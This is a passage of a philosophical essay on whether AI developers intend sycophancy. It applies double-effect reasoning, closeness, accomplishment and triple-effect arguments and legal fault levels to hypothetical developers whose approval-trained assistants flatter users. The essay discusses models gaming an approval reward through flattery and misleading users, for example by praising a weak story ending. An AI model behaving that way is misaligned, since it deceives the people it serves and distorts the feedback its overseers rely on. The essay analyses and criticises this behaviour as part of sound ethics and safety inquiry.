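The terror bomber in the basic example needs people to die. By contrast, the man's death in the cave does nothing to open the exit, though it is barely distinct from the means of opening it. The explorers therefore satisfy Mangan's third condition, that the bad effect must not produce the good one. Anyone who uses the doctrine against them has to show that they violate the second condition by intending the death, which seems to require a rule about closeness.

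FitzPatrick shows that the case of Bennett's bomber, though it resembles other closeness cases, has a simpler answer. The bomber plans to make the civilians seem dead by killing them, so their deaths are a means to his end. A train is still a traveller's means of getting somewhere even if he might have been equally happy with the bus, and the deaths are still the bomber's means even if he would have been just as happy with bombs that only knocked people out.

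The bomber can also reply that the blast itself makes people lie still, and that their deaths are a further result that doesn't help create the appearance. If that is true, he is in the same position as the explorers, and the simple answer no longer works. Lewis's bomber is in that position from the start, because the leaders react to the flash in the sky before anyone has died.

The closeness objection has two versions, one about harms that help cause the agent's end and another about harms that contribute nothing to it but are hard to separate from the means. An agent might answer the first by describing the intention more narrowly, for example by claiming to intend only that the victims seem dead. Tracing how the plan works shows that this only renames a step in it. In the second version, tracing the plan shows only that the harm was useless to the agent, which doesn't settle whether the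 agent intended it anyway.

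## Whether developers can call flattery a side effect

According to Premise 6, a developer cannot excuse flattery as a by-product. An accused developer could reply that it trained for approval and foresaw the flattery but didn't intend it. Nobody can tell from the reward signal alone whether that is true, because it depends on what the developer was trying to achieve.

The term "side effect" can make the defence look better than it is. Ashton (2022) points out in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* that AI safety researchers have used it for any harm that a reward function does not explicitly represent. Nearly all flattery would count under that definition, even flattery that a company was relying on, because a score for approval doesn't explicitly represent flattery. Ashton argues that we have to work out which effects somebody intended before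 we can say which are side effects.

### Three developers with the same reward

Three hypothetical developers train the same model on the same reward. As in the earlier example, a correct answer earns 2 points and flattery adds 0.5. At β = 4, the share of answers that flatter rises from 20% to 65%.

- Asha wants a helpful assistant. She uses approval to measure helpfulness and doesn't know that the reward favours flattery.
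- Boris also wants a helpful assistant. He has measured the effect of flattery on the reward, but he trains on it unchanged because correcting it would delay the release by a month.
- Clare wants people to approve of the assistant and keep using it, whatever their reasons. She has seen the same measurements as Boris. A colleague offered her a corrected reward, ready to use, and she turned it down because approval would fall.

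In all three cases flattery raises the score. The trained model's answers score 2.32 points on average. They would have scored 2.10 if the developer had held flattery at 20%. Accuracy would be above 99.9% either way, so the extra flattery adds 0.22 points of approval and makes no answer more likely to be correct.

Those 0.22 points have no value to Asha or Boris, who care about approval only as a sign of helpfulness, but they are part of what Clare wanted.

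The test from Ward and colleagues gives the same result. Suppose each developer had used the corrected reward, with a guarantee that the assistant would flatter users just as much anyway. Clare would have been equally happy with that, so she intended the flattery. Boris would still have lost a month, and the guarantee would not have given it back to him, so flattery was not his reason for acting. His defence is true and Clare's is false. Asha can't use the defence at all, because she didn't foresee the flattery, and has to plead ignorance instead. (By OpenAI's own account of the GPT-4o update, the company was closest to Asha, although some of its testers had sensed that something was off.)

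Developers often have mixed motives. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and no single benefit would have been enough. She intends all three, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which also results from her donation. A company might train on approval partly to make its assistant helpful and partly to keep its customers. If it wouldn't have trained on approval for helpfulness alone, and flattery helps to keep the customers, then the company intends the flattery too.

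### Approving of praise and believing it

Flattery is in the assistant's reply, and it helps to cause approval, which is in the user's reaction. Experiments can separate the two, as when Cheng and colleagues changed a reply's verdict but not its style. An assistant can also win approval without flattery, for instance by explaining a correction well. Clare might say that she intended only the approval and that flattery is merely very close to it, but she can settle this without the closeness debate, because flattery is one of several means to approval and she chose to keep it.

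It is harder to say whether she intends to mislead anyone. When the assistant praises the weak ending of the writer's story, the writer believes the praise and gives the reply a thumbs-up. Clare can say that she wanted the writer to enjoy the praise and didn't need the writer to be wrong about the ending. In a sense this is true, since her plan would work just as well if every ending deserved praise.

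The closeness objection applies directly here. Because the ending is weak, the writer's belief that it is strong constitutes being misled, rather than causing it as a separate event. Clare needs users to believe the praise and knows that some of it is false, so by FitzPatrick's rule about means that constitute a harm, she intends to mislead them.

It doesn't help her much that she doesn't know which users those will be, whereas Foot's cave explorers know who is stuck in the exit. A shopkeeper who tells every customer that a coat suits them means to mislead the customers it doesn't suit, even without knowing who they are.

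The comparison with the explorers is also weaker because flattery doesn't always mislead, whereas blowing a man to pieces always kills him. Some users deserve the praise, and others enjoy it without believing it. If Clare's plan needed users only to enjoy the praise, and not to believe it, any false beliefs would be a further result of the flattery, and she could call them a side effect.

Even Clare can call some of the later damage a side effect, though she would still need a good enough reason for causing it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people became less willing to repair a damaged relationship after the assistant took their side. If a friendship ends as a result, that is of no use to Clare, and it is a separate event from the user's false belief, as the death on Tuesday is separate from the knife wound on Monday.

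The harms also differ greatly in size, since philosophers developed the doctrine mainly for killing, and a false belief about a short story is trivial by comparison. The comparative version of the doctrine suits flattery better than an absolute ban because, under it, a developer would need a stronger justification for an assistant that encourages someone to stop taking their medicine than for one that overpraises poems.

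### Asking for whatever scores well

Suppose Clare had never seen the measurements. She asked for a model that people would approve of, and training produced one that turned out to flatter them. She could say she never chose flattery, because she never thought of it.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss designed a version of double effect that covers this kind of case. *Plans and their Accomplishment* (Pruss 2006) describes an eccentric magnate who always tells the truth. He offers to give billions to famine relief, saving a million lives, if you follow his instructions exactly. You must buy a gun, sneak into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first mammal you see is the zookeeper. You shoot, and later claim that you intended to kill only a mammal, not a human being.

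Pruss thinks that this may be strictly true, though it sounds like sophistry. You shot the zookeeper because he was the first mammal you saw, and his being human doesn't help explain why you did it. Knowing that he was human wouldn't change your intention if you didn't care. Pruss therefore asks what the agent *accomplished*, meaning whatever fulfilled the agent's plan. Your plan required a mammal's death, and a human being's death fulfilled it, so you accomplished a human being's death, however you describe your intention.

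Pruss applies the same idea to delegation. A chief executive tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and means it literally. The subordinate bombs a competitor's offices. The executive did not intend the bombing, because it was not part of her plan. Pruss thinks she would not have intended it even if she had known about it, because someone that ruthless might find it irrelevant. But her plan was for some process to win the contract, and the bombing was that process, so she accomplished it and is responsible for it.

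If we extend this account to training, Clare's ignorance makes little difference. She planned for the model to win approval by some behaviour or other, and that behaviour was flattery. She therefore accomplished both the flattery and the false beliefs through which it won approval.

Asha also planned for a high score, and flattery helped her model get one. But for Pruss, a plan succeeds fully only if it works as the agent intended. Someone who plans to eat a bologna sandwich and eats salami by mistake gets fed, but has not carried out the plan. Asha wanted the score to rise because the answers were becoming more helpful, so her plan failed where flattery raised the score instead. Boris's plan would have been no less successful without the flattery, so he did not accomplish the flattery either.

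This description of Asha's plan is generous. If she just told her team to get the score as high as possible, the flattery fulfilled her instruction. Pruss would still distinguish what she did from how far she is to blame. In one of his examples, Fred pipes chlorine gas under a door to kill what he thinks is a noisy rat, and kills his neighbour Jennifer. Pruss thinks Fred has done something wrong but isn't to blame for killing her if his ignorance was innocent, though he may be to blame for endangering people.

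Ashton uses a stricter rule, the "omelette requirement", under which anyone who intends an outcome also intends whatever they must bring about first to reach it. Ashton thinks this is particularly relevant to machine learning, where people set an objective and give little guidance on how to reach it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites a legal precedent, an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official.

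Whether the requirement covers flattery depends on how much approval the developer wants. A correct answer without flattery earns 2 points, so a model can score well without flattering anyone. But it needs flattery to average more than 2, and the trained model averages 2.32. A developer who keeps training after accuracy has levelled off, just because the score is still rising, is harder to excuse than one who stops.

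### Acting because users will be flattered

So far, all Boris has gained from the flattery is the month he saved by leaving it alone. Suppose instead that he wants the assistant to point out more of its users' mistakes. He expects users to dislike this so much that his company would cancel the release. He goes ahead only because he realises that flattery elsewhere in the conversation will keep their approval high enough.

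The philosopher Frances Kamm distinguishes doing something *because* it will have an effect from doing it *in order to* produce that effect, and this distinction might help Boris. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) explains and criticises it. You might want to give a party for fun, but only if you won't have to clean up alone. If you expect your friends to feel indebted to you and help, you give the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Their sense of debt only removes an obstacle. Boris could say the same about flattery, since his goal is an assistant that corrects people and the flattery only stops their annoyance from defeating that goal.

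Kamm suggests asking whether the agent would do anything extra to bring the effect about. In her example, a trolley is heading for five people, and someone can turn it onto a side track that loops back towards the five. It will stop only if it hits a person on the loop. Kamm thinks whoever turns the trolley need not intend to hit that person. They could, for instance, refuse to give the trolley an extra push if it would otherwise jump over the person, and could even try to pull the person clear.

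The matching question for Boris is what he would do if a colleague corrected the reward before training began. If he asked for the old reward back, he would be aiming at flattery. If he accepted the correction and the risk of how the company would respond, Kamm could say that he had acted because of the flattery without aiming at it.

Liao doubts that a test like this can show that someone lacks an intention. Suppose your mortal enemy asks you to pass the nuts at a party, and you pass them after noticing that they include a kind he is fatally allergic to. You hadn't been looking for a way to kill him, and you wouldn't try again if he declined them, but you clearly intend to kill him. A developer who notices that a reward favours flattery, and leaves the reward unchanged because flattery is good for business, could likewise intend the flattery.

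The distinction also depends on how we describe the goal. Liao finds it plausible that the host's goal is to have fun, but not that someone who turns the trolley wants only to stop it hitting the five people from the front. That person wants the trolley not to hit the five at all. Similarly, if Boris wants an assistant that corrects people and that they will keep using, flattery contributes directly to his goal.

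Ward and colleagues' test also implies that this version of Boris intends the flattery. He could have released the same assistant with a corrected reward. If users were guaranteed to get the flattery anyway, their approval would hold up and, leaving aside the month's delay, that alternative would be just as good. The test requires only one such alternative.

Liao questions whether Kamm's distinction matters morally, even if it is sound. Suppose you invite a rich friend to an expensive restaurant because you know they will insist on paying. You want a pleasant evening and not the money, but you are still taking advantage of your friend. Boris is likewise taking advantage of people's weakness for praise to get them to accept something they would otherwise reject.

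### If the optimiser intends nothing

Clare's responsibility rests on her own plan, which answers the objection to premise 6 that a training algorithm has no intentions and so nothing it produces can be anyone's means. People who set a mousetrap intend to catch mice, even though the trap has no intentions. Ashton notes that an owner who intends an algorithm to do something criminal is guilty in the same way as anyone who uses a tool to commit a crime.

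The law is less clear when a system learns a harmful behaviour that its owner did not intend. A person who knowingly helps with a crime can be guilty as an accessory, but only if someone else commits it. An algorithm can't commit a crime, so Ashton warns that nobody may be criminally responsible for some harms. Morally, though, the developer bears more of the responsibility because the optimiser has no intentions. Unlike the executive's subordinate, who could have refused to bomb the offices and shares the blame, a training algorithm can't refuse or be blamed.

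In a 2020 contract case, Singapore's Court of Appeal judged a program's trades by what its programmer had known. A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, left a trading program run by the company B2C2 with no market data. The program fell back on a price that its programmer had set nine months earlier, and traded at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake. The court asked whether the programmer, when writing the program, knew that anyone accepting that price would be doing so by mistake. Nobody could establish this, so Quoine's argument failed. The court relied on the fact that the program was deterministic, so the ruling may not carry over to systems that learn. For flattery, the matching question would be what Boris knew when he started the training run.

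### The chairman who didn't care

Another objection is that we may call flattery intended only because we disapprove of it. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) reports an experiment in which people in a Manhattan park read a story about a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment," and approves the programme. Asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said yes. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and 77% said he did not help the environment intentionally. A second experiment, about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire, had similar results.

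Boris is in much the same position as the chairman, so most people would probably say that he flattered users intentionally. Some philosophers think people say such things only to avoid seeming to excuse the chairman. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* by asking 67 people to rank four statements, two of which blamed the chairman. About 52% ranked first the statement that he was to blame and had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 21% ranked first the statement that he was to blame but had not harmed it intentionally. People could blame him by choosing either statement, so they apparently meant what they said about intention. This makes the objection more serious, because moral disapproval seems to affect the judgment itself and not just how people express it.

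However, the comparison between Boris and Clare relies on what each would do if the flattery were guaranteed or absent, and the answer is the same whether we judge the effect good or bad. Suppose the reward also happened to favour answers that dyslexic readers find easier to follow, and that Boris knew this and didn't care. By the same test, that benefit would be a side effect too. Disapproval could still influence the argument earlier, for example in how generously we describe Asha's plan.

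Doing something intentionally may also differ from intending it. Knobe notes that on Bratman's analysis, people can sometimes bring about a side effect intentionally. The public could therefore be right that Boris flattered users intentionally, even though flattery was neither his end nor his means. If so, saying "we didn't intend it" does little to excuse the flattery.

### Responsibility without double effect

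A critic could also say that the developer's intentions hardly matter. Boris knew that the model would flatter people, and he could have prevented it. That may be enough to hold him responsible.

Criminal law often works this way. Ashton describes a person who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The passengers' deaths don't help the plan, but the bomber knows they are virtually certain if the bomb explodes. Under English law, this *oblique intent* can be enough for murder.

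The American Model Penal Code, a template that many states have adapted, distinguishes several levels of fault. Flattery is not a crime, but the levels are a useful guide to blame:

| Level of fault | What the person has in mind | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aims at the result | Clare |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of the result | Boris |
| Recklessness | Knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk | Asha, if she suspected the problem |
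| Negligence | Misses a risk that a reasonable person would have seen | Asha, if she should have tested for it |

Asha's position would be even worse if she had avoided testing for sycophancy so that she wouldn't find any. Courts call this wilful blindness and sometimes treat it as knowledge.

Boris might say that he couldn't be sure the training would work. Ashton considers a similar excuse from someone who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane. The bomber still obliquely intends the deaths, because they are almost certain if the plan succeeds. Boris likewise knows that if training raises the score as he hopes, flattery will increase too.

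Ashton points out that when an automated system acts many times, even a tiny chance of harm each time can make some harm very likely. This weakens a developer's defence that serious harm is rare. If one answer in 10,000 seriously misleads someone, and the answers are independent, the chance that 100,000 answers will mislead nobody that badly is about 1 in 22,000.

But we would blame too many people if we judged them only by what they knew. Even a developer who penalises flattery knows that the model will still flatter someone, just as the tactical bomber knows that civilians will die. To separate careful developers from careless ones, we also have to ask how much good the training did and how easily they could have avoided the harm.

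The doctrine of double effect already covers both questions through its conditions about proportionate reasons and minimising harm. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) turn the doctrine into logical conditions for a machine's own actions. They add the condition that the action be unavoidable, in the sense that the agent would rather not be in a position to need it.

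Boris fails these conditions if a month's delay was minor compared with the harm it would have prevented. In that case, the first half of premise 6 is false of him and the second half is true. The flattery was a by-product of his training run, but he still can't excuse it as one. He would have a stronger case if every available correction had made the assistant much less useful, or if the flattery had been too subtle for anyone to detect.

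Philosophers disagree about what intention adds once these questions are answered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, associated with T. M. Scanlon, that intentions affect how we should judge a person's reasoning but not whether the act was permissible. On that view, if Boris and Clare order the same training run and expect the same results, either both act permissibly or neither does, though Clare's reasoning may be worse. Defenders of double effect would say that Clare also needs a stronger justification.

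Intention also affects what each developer is likely to do next. Boris would accept a correction that was free and caused no delay, but Clare has already refused one. If a regulator made them both penalise the flattery that a detector recognises, subtler flattery might replace it, and Boris would have a reason to look for it while Clare would have a reason not to.
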